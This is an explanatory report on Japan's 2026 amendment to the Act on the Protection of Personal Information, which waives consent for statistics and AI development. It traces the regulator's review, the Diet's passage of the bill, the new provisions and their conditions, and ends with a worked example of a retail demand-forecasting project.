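# Japan's 2026 privacy law amendment for AI development: its passage and the reaction to it

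## Japan's privacy law and parliament before the amendment

On 10 July 2026 the Diet, Japan's parliament, amended the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), the country's general privacy law. Once the main provisions take effect, companies will be able to share personal data, and to collect sensitive information that is already public, without asking the people concerned. They must use the data only to make statistics or for AI development that counts as making statistics. The government hopes the amendment will make Japan more competitive in AI. Jiji Press reported in *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026) that opponents wanted medical histories, criminal records and other sensitive data kept out of the exemption, and thought the new penalties for misuse were too weak.

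### Whom the APPI binds, and what it covers

The APPI dates from 2003. Its Japanese text, *個人情報の保護に関する法律* (2003), opens with a purpose clause that both sides of the 2026 dispute can quote. The law's aim is to protect individuals' rights and interests while taking into account the usefulness of personal information, which the clause connects with new industries and a vigorous economy.

Most of the act's duties apply to any business that uses a searchable database of personal information in its work. The definition has no size threshold, so it covers a clinic with a few hundred patients as well as an AI laboratory. Government bodies follow different rules, set out in a separate chapter. News organisations, professional writers, and religious and political groups are exempt when they handle information for those activities. The act also applies to foreign companies that handle information about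 people in Japan in connection with supplying goods or services there, as PwC explains in *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026).

Personal information is information about a living person that identifies that person by name, birth date or anything else in it. Information also qualifies if its holder could easily identify the person by matching it with other information. A purchase history filed under a customer number is therefore personal information if the shop can look the number up. Certain codes are enough on their own to make information personal, including digitised bodily features and the individual numbers on cards and documents.

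The APPI defines a narrower class of personal information called "special care-required personal information", or sensitive personal information for short. It covers race, creed, social status, medical history, criminal record and the fact of having suffered harm from a crime, and the cabinet can add items by order. Careless handling of any of this information could expose someone to unjust discrimination or prejudice.

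### The three consent rules

The APPI lets a business collect ordinary personal information without consent, as long as it does so honestly and tells people, or publishes, what it will use the information for. Three stricter rules were obstacles for AI developers.

Article 18 limits the use of personal information to a stated purpose. A business must state that purpose as specifically as it can, and it needs the person's prior consent to use the information beyond what the purpose requires. It can change the purpose only to something reasonably related to the old one. For example, a hospital that made scans to treat patients would normally need their consent before using the scans to develop a commercial product.

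Article 20(2) requires a business to have consent before it acquires sensitive personal information. The exceptions include legal duties, threats to life, public health and academic research. Another exception, which matters a great deal to anyone gathering training data from the web, covers sensitive information already made public by the person concerned, a government body, an academic institution, a news organisation or another listed party. It applies to a singer's post about their own illness but generally not to a fan's post about it, and software that copies millions of pages can't easily distinguish the two.

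Article 27(1) also requires prior consent, with similar exceptions, for giving personal data to a third party, meaning another organisation. Personal data is personal information that forms part of a database. A contractor working on a company's behalf, within the company's stated purpose, does not count as a third party, so a bank could already hire an AI firm to analyse its records. The bank would generally need its customers' consent to give the AI firm those records to build the firm's own model. For recipients abroad, Article 28 requires consent specifically to the foreign transfer, unless the country or the recipient meets Japanese standards.

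The academic exemption is narrower than its wording suggests. Ordinary private hospitals and clinics fell outside it even when they took part in medical research, as the scholar Fumio Shimpo pointed out in *個人情報保護法の制度的課題と令和 7 年改正に向けた考察* (新保, 2025). Under the official guidelines, product development also doesn't count as academic research, so the exemption excludes most of what an AI company does.

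### Ways round consent

A business without consent had other routes, each with a catch.

Under the opt-out route in Article 27(2), a company may pass on personal data until the person objects. It must first announce which data it passes on, how, and how people can object, and it must file the same details with the regulator. The route cannot be used for sensitive personal information, data obtained by deceit, or data the company received through another company's opt-out. A separate provision lets a defined group of organisations use data jointly, if they announce in advance who they are, what they will share, for what purpose and who is responsible.

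Companies can share anonymised data more freely. The company must process the records to the regulator's standards so that nobody can identify an individual or restore the original data. It must also publish the kinds of information involved, and the recipient may not try to identify the people. Pseudonymisation is a lighter treatment in which the company removes names and similar identifiers, so that a record identifies a person only when combined with other information. The company may then use the data internally for new purposes, but it generally may not give them to anyone except contractors and joint users.

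A developer who wanted detailed records from several unrelated organisations usually had to choose between asking every individual for consent and using data with much of the detail removed. Shimpo says demand for such analysis across organisations is rising rapidly.

Article 69 of the act already allowed government bodies to hand over personal information solely for making statistics or for academic research, unless this was likely to harm someone's interests unjustly. Businesses had no equivalent exception for statistics.

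### The 2023 warning to OpenAI

The Personal Information Protection Commission ("the commission"), the independent regulator that enforces the APPI, applied these rules to a large AI developer in June 2023. It sent a warning dated 1 June to two OpenAI companies and released a summary the next day, in 個人情報保護委員会's *生成 AI サービスの利用に関する注意喚起等について* (2023). OpenAI was not to acquire sensitive personal information without prior consent, whether about ChatGPT's users or about anybody else, unless one of the exceptions in Article 20(2) applied. For material that OpenAI collected for machine learning, the commission asked for four steps:

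1. Take measures to keep sensitive personal information out of what it collects.
2. As soon as possible after collection, reduce whatever may have got in anyway.
3. If some still comes to light, delete it or make the individual unidentifiable, as soon as possible and before processing the material into a training dataset.
4. Comply when the person concerned or the commission asks it not to collect such information from a particular site or third party, unless it has a legitimate reason to refuse.

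In the third step, the commission put the clean-up before training, and nothing in the summary suggests that training would solve the problem. Three years later, the lawyer Masayuki Watanabe was still citing that step as a guide to how companies should treat sensitive data under the new exception, in *令和８年改正個人情報保護法案 国会審議状況のご報告* (渡邉, 2026).

The commission also asked OpenAI not to use any sensitive information in prompts that users had chosen to withhold from training, and to explain in Japanese, to both users and non-users, what it used personal information for. In a general notice issued at the same time, the commission warned OpenAI's business customers that they might break the law if they typed personal data into a chatbot without consent and the provider used the data for anything besides producing the answer. It said they should make sure that the provider would not train on the data.

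The warning was mild in form. The commission issued guidance, which ranks below recommendations and orders, and said it was acting on the concerns it had identified so far and might do more. A company that disobeys an order risks a criminal fine of up to ¥100 million. The APPI did not provide for administrative fines, which the commission could have imposed by itself.

Shimpo considers it extremely difficult, technically, to prove that training data contain no sensitive information, and unrealistic to search a large dataset exhaustively. On this view, the law has to be based on the assumption that the data contain some. If that is right, a developer could carry out all four steps in good faith and still hold information that it needed consent to acquire under Article 20(2).

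### The three-yearly review and the commission

The 2026 amendment came out of a regular review of the APPI, which the commission ran starting in November 2023. When the Diet amended the act in 2020, it required the government to review it every three years in light of international trends, advances in information technology and the growth of new industries that use personal information (Article 10 of the supplementary provisions). The 2015 amendment had already called for a review every three years. The government has to change the law only if it finds a change necessary.

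The commission is under the prime minister's jurisdiction but makes its decisions independently. It has a chair and eight members, whom the prime minister appoints for five-year terms with the consent of both houses of the Diet. The prime minister can dismiss them only on listed grounds, such as bankruptcy, a prison sentence, incapacity or misconduct. They may not hold office in a political party. The membership must include people who know consumer protection, information technology and private business.

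Despite this independence, the commission cannot change the act itself. It can write binding rules to carry out the act, and the 2026 amendment leaves much to those rules. But the amendment itself required the cabinet to adopt a bill and the Diet to pass it.

### The Diet and its parties

The Diet has a lower house, the House of Representatives, and an upper house, the House of Councillors. *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の成立のご報告* (渡邉, 2026) sets out the stages of this bill, which followed the usual course for a cabinet bill. The cabinet approves the text and submits it to one house, in this case the lower. A committee there questions ministers and officials, hears outside experts and votes, and then the full house votes. The other house then does the same. A committee that approves a bill can also adopt a supplementary resolution, a non-binding list of requests to the government that often indicates what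 the detailed rules will contain. If the upper house rejects a bill, the lower house can still enact it by passing it again with a two-thirds majority.

The government had enough seats to use that last rule in 2026. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) governs in coalition with the Japan Innovation Party. Jiji Press' *Table of Seat Tallies in Japan Lower House Election (Final)* (2026) shows that the LDP won 316 seats in the election of 8 February, up from 198, and its partner won 36. The lower house has 465 members. A majority is 233, according to Wikipedia's *2026 Japanese general election*, and two-thirds is 310. The LDP could therefore pass any bill in the lower house and override the upper house without its partner's votes.

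The coalition appears to have had no majority of its own in the upper house. The LDP and its previous partner lost their majority there in the July 2025 election, and the next upper-house election is not due until 2028. Eleven days after the lower-house landslide, someone on the LDP side said in Jiji Press' *LDP’s Aso Faction Grows to Record 60 Members* (2026) that the party was "barely getting by" in the upper house. Two opposition parties, the Democratic Party for the People (which had won 28 lower-house seats) and the small Team Mirai, supplied extra votes for the privacy bill. Without them the bill might have failed in the upper house, though the lower house could then have revived it.

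The main opposition had partly merged. According to the Wikipedia article *Centrist Reform Alliance*, the Constitutional Democratic Party and Komeito formed the Centrist Reform Alliance in January 2026, shortly before the election. The alliance fell from 172 lower-house seats to 49 in the vote but was still the largest opposition party in that house. In the upper house, the Constitutional Democrats and Komeito remained separate groups. The three parties coordinate, and a Constitutional Democratic executive paper of 22 April, 立憲民主党 (2026), lists their joint policy council. The alliance, which criticised the bill in May, was therefore closely linked to the Constitutional Democrats and Komeito, which criticised it in July. Sanseito, a nationalist party with 15 lower-house seats, and the Japanese Communist Party, with four, opposed the bill from opposite ends of the political spectrum.

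## From the commission's review to the cabinet's bill

The commission opened its review on 15 November 2023, and the bill took almost two and a half years. For the first year, the commission worked mainly on tighter rules. The exception for statistics and AI development took shape only in the winter of 2024–25, after business groups asked the commission to reconsider the fundamentals.

### The interim summary of June 2024

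The commission first heard from interested organisations. It published a list of topics in February 2024, began hearing from scholars in April and issued an interim summary on 27 June. At that point it hoped to amend the law in 2025, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's client alert *個人情報保護委員会：3年ごと見直しの中間整理を発表* (2024).

Two of the summary's three main parts pointed towards heavier duties for business. One covered individuals' rights, including children's data, biometric data and companies that sell data through the opt-out route, and the other covered supervision (fines, orders, criminal penalties and breach reports). The third concerned easier use of data. There the commission kept to the reasoning behind the existing exceptions, which, as its paper of 22 January 2025 recalled, waive consent for uses that benefit society or serve the public interest. An AI developer seeking data without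 consent would have had to argue for it on those grounds.

Business groups were wary. The Japan Association of New Economy told the commission not to rush, and pointed out that a review every three years need not mean a new law every three years. JEITA, the electronics industry association, wanted any tighter rules limited to what was necessary, arguing that conscientious companies interpret new rules most strictly and so end up with the most extra work. JIPDEC (2024), a foundation that promotes the information economy, noted that some camera systems only count people or trace their movements, without trying to identify anyone, and asked the commission to take such differences in purpose into account.

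The public had until 29 July to comment. The commission received 2,448 comments from 1,731 respondents, all but 72 of them individuals. About three-fifths of the comments, 1,486, were about generative AI. Children's data drew 150, biometric data 120, and fines, which later became the main dispute with business, only 52. The commission sorted the comments by topic, so these figures don't measure support for generative AI.

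### An expert group for fines and collective suits

The commission took administrative fines and collective suits out of the general discussion and gave them to a separate expert group. The APPI still lacked administrative fines. Collective suits would let approved consumer organisations go to court to stop unlawful uses of data or recover people's losses. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025) explains that the commission thought both measures would greatly affect businesses and individuals, and that it needed to do more to build consensus. The expert group met seven times from July 2024 and reported on 25 December.

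The report recorded the arguments over whether Japan needed the two measures and how they might work, but did not settle either question. The commission's slides of 24 April 2025 show that in March it still proposed only to continue the discussion. By March it had fairly specific proposals on almost everything else.

### The commission rethinks consent

In the consultation, business associations said the commission should settle the law's basic purpose before arguing about particular rules. The commission took up the suggestion in a paper of 16 October 2024, which it later attached to a summary of the hearings that followed.

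The paper began by explaining that the APPI's notice and consent rules let people monitor a company and object. The commission asked whether this was needed where the use of data would have no concrete effect on any particular person, such as in statistical work that aims only at general results. But it added that someone who regards control over their own data as a right might want to be asked even if the use could do them no harm.

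Between 21 November and 5 December 2024, officials put these questions to 11 scholars and 17 organisations and heard two views of consent. Some participants saw it as a way to control companies' conduct, and they broadly agreed that companies need not involve people in uses that don't directly affect them. Others saw consent as part of a right to decide what happens to one's own information, but they disagreed about how far the right goes. Their positions ranged from the view that people own their data and may refuse any use to the view that the needs of society and the cost of asking everybody limit the right.

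Most participants who discussed generative AI thought developers did not need to involve individuals. They reasoned that training turns the data into parameters (the numbers that make up a model), which contain no personal information. A minority wanted people to have a say in whether developers train on their information. AI specialists said one person's refusal would hardly change the model, while finding and deleting everything about that person in the training data would be extremely hard. They thought it more realistic to control what the model produces.

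The commission adopted the first account of consent, with some hedging, in its paper of 22 January 2025. It would now consider whether a use directly affects individuals' rights and interests, as well as whether it benefits the public. On that basis it suggested waiving consent for statistics, including AI development that counts as making statistics. A developer would no longer have to show public benefit if the results did not correspond to particular people.

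The same paper added two subjects that the interim summary had not covered in this form: the duties of companies that process data for others, and when a company must tell people about a data breach. Detailed proposals followed on 5 and 19 February, and the commission combined them in a paper of 5 March 2025. The commission proposed the statistics exception subject to conditions, chiefly public notice, a written agreement between the companies and a ban on other uses. It also proposed a matching extension for government bodies, which could already share data for statistics.

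### What the scholars and organisations told the commission

By 16 April 2025, eight scholars and 22 organisations had submitted opinions on the new direction. The organisations included the business federation Keidanren, the Japan Deep Learning Association, consumer groups, the bar federation and the national associations of doctors, dentists and pharmacists. The commission published a summary of the opinions without attributing them.

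Many respondents supported looser consent, but several wanted safeguards in return. One called the AI proposal long awaited by industry and the reforms as a whole well balanced, but said the proposal had to come as a single package with fines and collective suits. Another said such measures were needed to give recipients of data an incentive to comply, because a company handing over data can't easily know in advance whether the recipient will use them only for statistics. A third doubted that duties on recipients would be enough, since some might never intend to obey, and wanted recipients to be independently certified.

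Business respondents mostly asked for a wide exception with little paperwork. Some thought the law should treat AI, including generative AI, as equivalent to statistics unless there was a reason not to. Consumer-minded respondents called the proposal premature, and one wanted the government to license or register the companies involved. A respondent concerned with medicine found it hard to accept that named patient records might go to businesses with little understanding of privacy. One objection to the extension for government bodies was that the state collects much of its information by compulsion.

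These respondents agreed to a fair extent on the principle but much less on the safeguards. Their views do not show how opinion divided overall, because the commission chose whom to consult. One respondent also doubted that Japan's legislative process would give civil society a fair hearing.

### Why no bill reached the Diet in 2025

The Diet's 2025 ordinary session ended without a privacy bill. The Japan Times reported that strong business opposition to fines led to the postponement. Shimpo also describes business objections to fines as one of the twists in the review.

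The commission's own work was still far from a bill, which probably mattered too. In mid-April it was still publishing opinions and had not decided whether to propose fines. One respondent welcomed the March paper because the discussion had at last reached its "starting line".

Satoru Tezuka, who became the commission's chair in May 2025, nevertheless told the newspaper that Japan "should introduce" fines on profits from the misuse of personal information. He presented the fines as a help to the AI industry. The commission believed people would share data more readily if they trusted the law to deal with abuse, so it did not want to loosen consent requirements without also strengthening enforcement.

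### The cabinet ties the reform to AI and data policy

While the bill was on hold, the cabinet included the reform in its economic plans. In December 2024 the government had set up a study group on data use in medicine, finance and industry. On 13 June 2025 the cabinet approved several documents that drew on the group's work, and the commission quotes them in its policy paper of 9 January 2026.

In its annual economic policy, the cabinet promised to establish a virtuous circle between data and AI. It planned a general law on data use and described the privacy amendment as supporting that law. According to *Japan*, by the lawyers Ishikawa and Takiguchi (2025), the government aimed in its accompanying data policy to submit its data-use legislation to the 2026 ordinary Diet session.

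The regulatory reform plan was more specific. Under the heading of health and medical care, the cabinet asked the commission to examine consent for statistics, for public health and for research by hospitals, and then promptly submit a bill. It also wanted enforcement measures in the same bill. In its digital plan, the cabinet mentioned fines, orders and criminal penalties but warned that they should not unduly discourage economic activity, so both sides of the argument over fines could find support in these documents.

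The AI basic plan of 23 December 2025, whose subtitle promises Japan's revival through trustworthy AI, explicitly linked changes in the privacy law to AI development. Among the measures to spread the use of AI, the cabinet listed better enforcement and consent rules that would help AI development classed as making statistics, and it assigned this work to the commission. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi drew attention at the end of the year when she said the privacy law would change too. The lawyer Yoichiro Itakura traced the news reports to this entry in the plan, in *個人情報保護法第二次3年ごと見直しとデータ利活用関係法制の現状* (板倉, 2026).

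The commission had raised the question of an exception in October 2024 and suggested one in January 2025, eleven months before the AI plan. The cabinet took this item from the regulator's periodic review and made it part of the government's economic programme.

Itakura says the government first planned its data-use law as an overhaul of the basic act on public and private data, but settled for amending the law on digital administration. Under the government's outline of the amendment bill, a business whose plan for using state-held data has been certified can ask ministries for the data. During certification, the commission and other authorities check that the plan complies with the privacy law.

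### The policy paper of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 the commission settled what it wanted in the bill, under four headings that it called pillars:

1. Promoting the proper use of data, which included the statistics exception.
2. Matching the rules to the risk, with provisions on children, facial data, processors and breach notices.
3. Preventing improper use, with provisions on contact details and opt-out sellers.
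4. Making companies comply, through orders, criminal penalties and fines.

Itakura told companies in February that they would have to read the January paper alongside the one from March 2025, because it mainly fills gaps in the earlier paper. The commission had changed some of its positions between the two.

| Subject | March 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics exception | Proposal with conditions | Same proposal, with an express limit to low-risk cases listed in commission rules |
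| Administrative fines | Open question | Firm proposal, for listed violations only |
| Collective suits | Open question | No proposal in this review |
| Data processors | General plan to review their duties | Detailed proposal |
| Breach reports to the commission | Proposal for fewer preliminary reports | Further study |
| Under-16s, facial data, opt-out sellers, contact details | Proposals | Same proposals in outline |

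The biggest proposal left out of the bill was to allow collective suits. The commission said that the parties concerned had not yet built the cooperative relations such suits would need, and that it was unclear how consumer litigation fitted a law meant to protect individuals' rights. It offered instead to improve its telephone advice line and encourage companies to listen to people's concerns. The news service MLex ran the headline *Japan proposes looser data privacy law to support AI, puts class action on hold*.

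Fines remained, but in a narrow form. Itakura notes that an earlier plan had pointed towards fining companies for serious data leaks, but the commission left leaks off the final list. Respondents who had asked for a package of looser consent, fines and collective suits got looser consent and limited fines, but no collective suits.

The delay over breach reports was less controversial. A company now files a preliminary report within three to five days of learning of a reportable breach and a full report later. In March the commission had offered to waive some preliminary reports if an outside body had checked the company's procedures. It also wanted companies to report unlawful sharing of data, which was not required. By January it was trying to align breach reporting with a new cybersecurity law, so that a company hit by a cyberattack could use a single form and reporting desk. According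 to Itakura, the most common reported breach is a leak of sensitive information about a single person, which suggests that much of the paperwork concerns small incidents.

### The bill of 7 April 2026

The cabinet approved the bill on 7 April 2026, according to MLex's *Japan cabinet approves bill to amend personal data law for parliament submission* (2026). The cabinet submitted it that day to the House of Representatives as Bill No. 54 of the session, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cabinet submitted to House of Representatives the Bill amending Act on Protection*. Itakura had expected the bill around May.

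The bill went well beyond the dispute over AI. Watanabe and three fellow lawyers described it as a reconstruction of the whole system. The bill would also amend the law on Japan's national identification numbers and the Next-Generation Medical Infrastructure Act, which governs the pooling of patient records for research.

Besides the statistics exception, the bill would waive consent where a use plainly does not go against the person's wishes or harm their interests. This mainly covers uses that a company needs to carry out a contract. For example, a booking site has to give a guest's name to the hotel, and a bank has to give a sender's details to the foreign bank receiving a transfer. Itakura expects the commission to interpret this much as European regulators interpret their own contract rule, which lets a shop use an address for delivery but doesn't let it claim that targeted advertising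 is necessary for the contract. Other provisions would relax consent requirements for public health and for research by hospitals.

#### Children under 16

When the APPI requires a company to notify a person or get their consent, the bill would have the company go to a parent or other legal guardian instead if the person is under 16. There are exceptions, such as when the company has good reason not to know the child's age. Baker McKenzie (2026) adds that a request to stop using a child's data would generally no longer need a statutory reason, with an exception if the guardian consented when the company collected the data. Companies would also have to try to put children's best interests first.

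The commission took the age from its existing guidance and from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Shimpo points out that the American law on children's online privacy covers only children under 13, so Japan would protect a wider group. But high school pupils in the same class would fall under different rules depending on their birthdays.

Verifying ages and parental consent online will be harder. Japan has no simple way to confirm who a child's guardian is. Itakura thinks important services might have to ask for family registers, while a checkbox confirming a parent's consent would be realistic for the rest. It is unclear whether the commission will accept a checkbox. Shimpo warns that some American companies closed children's services because compliance cost too much, and wants the government to check whether the same could happen in Japan.

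#### Facial feature data

The interim summary discussed biometric data in general. By 2025 the commission had narrowed its attention to data that a company can collect easily and without the person noticing, above all measurements of the face. A face changes little, so someone with cameras in several places could follow a person's movements for years. The new rules concern the numerical data that software extracts from a photograph to recognise someone, not ordinary photographs themselves.

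Companies that hold such data would have to publish who they are, what they use the data for, which physical features the data come from and how people can exercise their rights. People could ask a company to stop using the data without showing that it had broken the law, again with exceptions. Companies could no longer sell or share the data through the opt-out route.

How useful these rights are will depend on the details. Itakura expects that a website notice would not be enough for cameras in a station, and that operators would have to put up signs beforehand. A company that holds only a person's face data may have to ask for another photograph to find the record that the person wants it to stop using.

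#### Companies that process data for others

A company that hires a contractor to process personal data must supervise the contractor. The commission found that this supervision often failed and that some contractors used clients' data for their own purposes. The bill would expressly forbid contractors from handling the data beyond what the work requires, except where another law allows it or in emergencies such as disaster rescues.

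Most of the APPI's duties would no longer apply to contractors that make no decisions about the data, such as a firm that types records into a database exactly as the client instructs. The contract would have to fix how the contractor handles the data and let the client monitor it. Under the January design, the contractor would still have to stay within the scope of the job and keep the data secure.

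Itakura was not sure how much this would change. A list of purchases may be personal data for the shop but not for a contractor that receives only the list. The January paper did not make clear which duties such a contractor would have.

#### Breach notices

A company that has to report a breach to the commission must currently also tell the people affected, unless that is difficult. The bill would let the company take other measures instead when not telling them is unlikely to harm anyone. The commission's example is a leak of internal user numbers that mean nothing to whoever obtains them. The company would still have to report the breach to the commission, and telling the people affected would remain the general rule.

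#### Opt-out sellers and contact details

Two further provisions came largely from concern about crime. Fraud and robbery gangs in Japan use lists of potential victims, and the commission found that a data seller had supplied a list to a broker despite knowing that the broker resold to lawbreakers. The bill would require a company that passes on data through the opt-out route to check first who the recipient is and what the data are for. The commission had also proposed a penalty for recipients who lie. Itakura worries that the checks might make the business model unworkable for legitimate businesses, such as sellers of map data, which have never had to identify every customer.

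The other provision covers information that lets someone contact a person without necessarily identifying them, such as an email address, a telephone number or a cookie ID (a code used to recognise a web browser). These details often fall outside the definition of personal information, but a criminal can use an email address to send a fake bank message, and a company can use it to connect records from different sources. The commission gave the example of an online counselling service that promises to use health information only for treatment, then passes it to others for advertising, together with users' email addresses.

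Watanabe lists this category in the bill as "contactable person-related information". The bill would not give it the APPI's full protection. Companies could still collect and share it without the consent they need for personal data, but they could not obtain it by deceit or use it in ways that encourage unlawful or unjust acts.

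## What the statistics exception allows

Three provisions make up the statistics exception. Article 2(13) defines the activity that qualifies. Article 30-2 lets companies collect and share personal information for that activity without consent, and Article 31-3 covers related data that do not identify anyone by themselves. None is in force yet. According to Watanabe, who has published an article-by-article account of the enacted law, the cabinet can choose any starting date up to 16 July 2028. The definition also depends on rules the commission has not yet written.

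### The definition of making statistics

Under Article 2(13), a company makes statistics when it takes a large body of information, extracts details of the items in it, classifies, compares or otherwise analyses them, and produces information about the tendencies or character of the whole. Watanabe divides the definition into five tests, and an activity has to pass all of them:

1. The company works from a large amount of information. The purchases of 100,000 people would do, but a judgement about one person's creditworthiness would not.
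2. It extracts, classifies, compares or otherwise analyses the items. Sorting customers by age or region passes this test, and building a profile of one customer fails it.
3. The result describes a tendency or characteristic, such as how a disease is spreading. An estimate of one person's medical history does not.
4. The result is not information about an individual. Statistical tables and general-purpose AI models pass, while personal scores and evaluations fail.
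5. The activity is one that the commission's rules recognise as unlikely to harm people's rights and interests.

The wording fits conventional statistics, such as census tables, more obviously than chatbots. Watanabe and three colleagues pointed out in May that the bill did not single out generative AI. Developers train a model by running software that finds patterns across a very large number of examples, and the government told the Diet that this can be interpreted as making statistics. The commission's paper of 5 February 2025 had described the intended results as general, widely usable findings that no longer correspond to particular individuals. Experts disagree about whether a trained model always fits that description.

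Plenty of AI work falls outside the definition. Watanabe thinks developers have to consider each stage of a project and each output separately. The first stage of building a language model, in which it learns general patterns of language from a large amount of text, can qualify, but a system that scores individual job applicants generally cannot. He says software that estimates a person's health risks and shows them the result needs careful examination. Later stages can also take a project outside the exception, such as when a developer adjusts a finished model to one person's tastes and past behaviour, or when a company feeds customer files into a chatbot to get an answer about each customer.

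According to Watanabe, the test is whether the output can be traced back to a particular person, regardless of whether the work is called "statistics" or "AI training."

### Two ways to get data without consent

Article 30-2(1) lets a company collect sensitive personal information that is already public. The APPI's existing exception for public information depends on who published it, while the new provision, according to Watanabe, depends on whether the information is public when the company collects it. The new provision covers an illness that someone mentions on an open profile or that a newspaper reports, but not the same fact taken from a closed database. The 1 October 2026 draft by the commission's secretariat gives web scraping (using software to copy web pages in bulk) as the typical method.

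Article 30-2(5) lets a company give personal data to another organisation without the consent required under Article 27(1), even if this goes beyond the purpose for which the company collected the data. The recipient, which can be a business of any size, a sole trader, a ministry or a local government, may also acquire sensitive information this way.

Companies can share data in this way even if it is not public. Watanabe warns against confusing the two routes, because the "already public" condition applies only to collecting sensitive information under Article 30-2(1). The government confirmed in the Diet that organisations could share unpublished medical histories with names attached, which is why hospitals became so prominent in the debate.

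Article 31-3 extends the sharing rules to "personally referable information". *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data* (Rijo, 2026) gives cookie IDs and browsing histories as examples. An advertising firm may hold a browsing history without being able to tell whose it is, while a shop that receives the history can match it with a customer account. The APPI already requires the firm to check that the person has consented if it expects the recipient to make that match. Article 31-3 gives companies a way to share such information for statistics. If the recipient acquires it as personal data, the duties are much the same as under Article 30-2. Watanabe thinks this closes a loophole, because companies might otherwise have shared data freely by keeping it just short of the definition of personal data.

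The amendment also widens the existing statistics exception for government bodies to cover everything in the new definition, including AI development.

### The conditions

A company can use the exception only if making statistics is its sole purpose. A retailer, for example, could not share customer records under the exception for both a sales forecast and a mailing campaign. The only other purpose the exception allows is collecting publicly available sensitive information to pass on to someone else who will make statistics.

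#### Publication

Before collecting or sharing data, the companies must publish their names, a description of the statistics or AI development, and any other details the commission requires. When one organisation supplies data to another, the published information must name both. Watanabe advises them to agree on the wording in their contract so that their notices match.

The duty continues for as long as the company handles the data. The company generally has to announce substantive changes in advance, but can publish formal ones, such as a new company name, promptly afterwards. Watanabe expects companies to have to give details including the source and type of data, whether they will pass it on, and a contact point. This could be awkward for developers of generative AI, who often change their training data and intended uses as they go along, because an accurate notice could be out of date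 within weeks.

#### Written agreement

Companies that share data must also have a written or electronic agreement stating that they are doing so under Article 30-2(5), so the recipient knows from the start that it is not getting ordinary customer data. This condition does not apply to a company that scrapes public pages, because there is no other party to sign an agreement with.

#### Other uses and further sharing

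The company may use the data only for the work it has announced, not for marketing, hiring or scoring individuals. The restriction also applies within the company, so a research department that obtained data for an announced project cannot share them with the sales department for another purpose.

A recipient generally may not give the data to anyone else, and it cannot use the exception again to do so. For example, a company that scrapes public information can supply it to a developer under Article 30-2(5), but the developer generally may not pass it on. Both companies can still hire contractors to work on the data, as long as they supervise the contractors.

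These duties apply to the recipient directly by law, as well as through its contract with the supplier. The recipient must keep the data secure and supervise its staff. A foreign recipient must also have a data protection system that meets Japanese standards.

#### Necessity

A company may collect public sensitive information or receive data from another organisation only if it needs to handle the data for the stated statistics or AI development.

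How strict the exception is depends largely on whether suppliers must remove names and other identifying details. The government told the Diet that it would not require every supplier to do so, because it thought a blanket duty would be too burdensome. Deleting a column of names from a table is easy, but a hospital's free-text notes may mention names anywhere. But the government also said that a supplier would break the law if it carelessly handed over names that were clearly unnecessary for the project and easy to delete.

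The secretariat's draft expresses the same idea by barring a company from sharing data that carry a high risk of harm, are unnecessary for the statistics, and are not technically difficult to delete. The government's answer suggests that the ban applies only when all three conditions are met. If so, a company could share unnecessary data that carry a high risk of harm, provided they were too difficult to remove. People would then have less protection when their personal details are scattered through documents, recordings or images than when they are kept in well-organized records.

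### What the act does not require

Companies using the exception do not have to tell the people whose data they use. Instead, a public notice names the companies and describes the project, so anyone who wants to know whether their records are involved has to work out which companies might hold them and then look for the notices.

Unlike the opt-out route, the exception also gives people no general right to refuse. Article 35 still lets them ask a company to stop using, erase or stop sharing their data, and the secretariat lists such requests among the safeguards. But outside the new rules on children and facial data, a request usually needs a statutory ground, such as unlawful handling, so objecting to AI training would not be enough by itself.

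Nobody has to approve a project beforehand. The government decided against advance examination and independent audits, and plans to rely on guidelines, agreements between the companies and investigations after the event. When legislators asked about certifying the companies that receive medical data, the government replied that this would restrict entry and defeat the purpose of encouraging data use.

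Finally, the exception includes no general duty to remove names first, though the commission may fill much of that gap. The government repeatedly told the Diet that it intended the rules and guidelines to move companies towards deleting or pseudonymising data, or applying privacy-enhancing technologies, before they share data or train on them. These technologies include differential privacy (adding calculated noise so that no one record stands out) and federated learning (training a model where the data already are, without gathering them in one place). Watanabe describes combining measures at several stages: removing details before sharing, limiting exposure during training, filtering the model's output, and checking afterwards whether anyone can still identify people. If the commission makes such measures binding, many companies will have to clean their data. If it only recommends them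 in guidance, protection will depend mostly on the necessity condition.

### An example: retailers and a demand forecast

Watanabe reports that services combining several companies' data are spreading in many industries, for uses ranging from market research to AI training data. For example, three supermarket chains might have loyalty-card records showing what each named customer bought, where and when. A software developer might want to train one model on all three sets to predict how much of each product a shop will sell.

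A single chain could hire the developer as a contractor without customers' consent or a public notice, and Watanabe recommends that companies check this option first. But in his reading, a contractor exceeds its role if it combines several clients' data for analysis or uses the data to train a general model. The three chains therefore need either their customers' consent or the statistics exception.

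Using the exception moves some of the work around. The chains would no longer have to supervise the developer as they would a contractor, but both sides would have to publish notices and sign agreements, and the law would bind the developer directly. The project would go roughly as follows:

1. The chains and the developer decide what the model will predict and which data it needs. It needs products, prices, quantities, shops and dates. It has no obvious need for names, home addresses or telephone numbers, which the chains can easily delete, so under the necessity condition they should do so.
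2. Each chain and the developer publish their names and a description of the forecasting project.
3. Each chain signs an agreement with the developer stating that it is supplying the data under Article 30-2(5).
4. The chains hand over the records. The secretariat also considers it desirable for a supplier to check and record what the recipient plans to produce, which data it needs and what safeguards it has.
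5. The developer trains the model. The result is a forecast such as "this shop will sell 140 cartons of milk on Friday".
6. The developer keeps its notice up to date while it holds the records, protects them, uses them for nothing else and, under the secretariat's draft, deletes them when it no longer needs them.

No customer has consented, and the chains have not had to contact anyone. The forecast meets the definition because it describes sales across many shoppers and gives no information about any one of them.

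The chains' best reason for leaving the names in would be to recognise the same shopper in all three sets of records. That might improve the forecast a little, since a customer who buys nappies at one chain is less likely to buy them at another. However, Watanabe lists combining one person's records from several services among the practices that will be hard to justify even under the amended law. If the commission agrees, including names will rarely be justified in a project like this one. Names in free-text delivery notes are a harder case. The government's explanation suggests that the chains may share the notes unaltered if the developer needs them and the chains cannot reliably remove the names.

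The developer also has to avoid dividing the results too finely. If only one household near a small shop buys a certain medical food, a table of that shop's sales reveals something about the household. Watanabe's list of doubtful practices also includes outputs like this, where small counts make people identifiable.

#### Changing the output to a score for each customer

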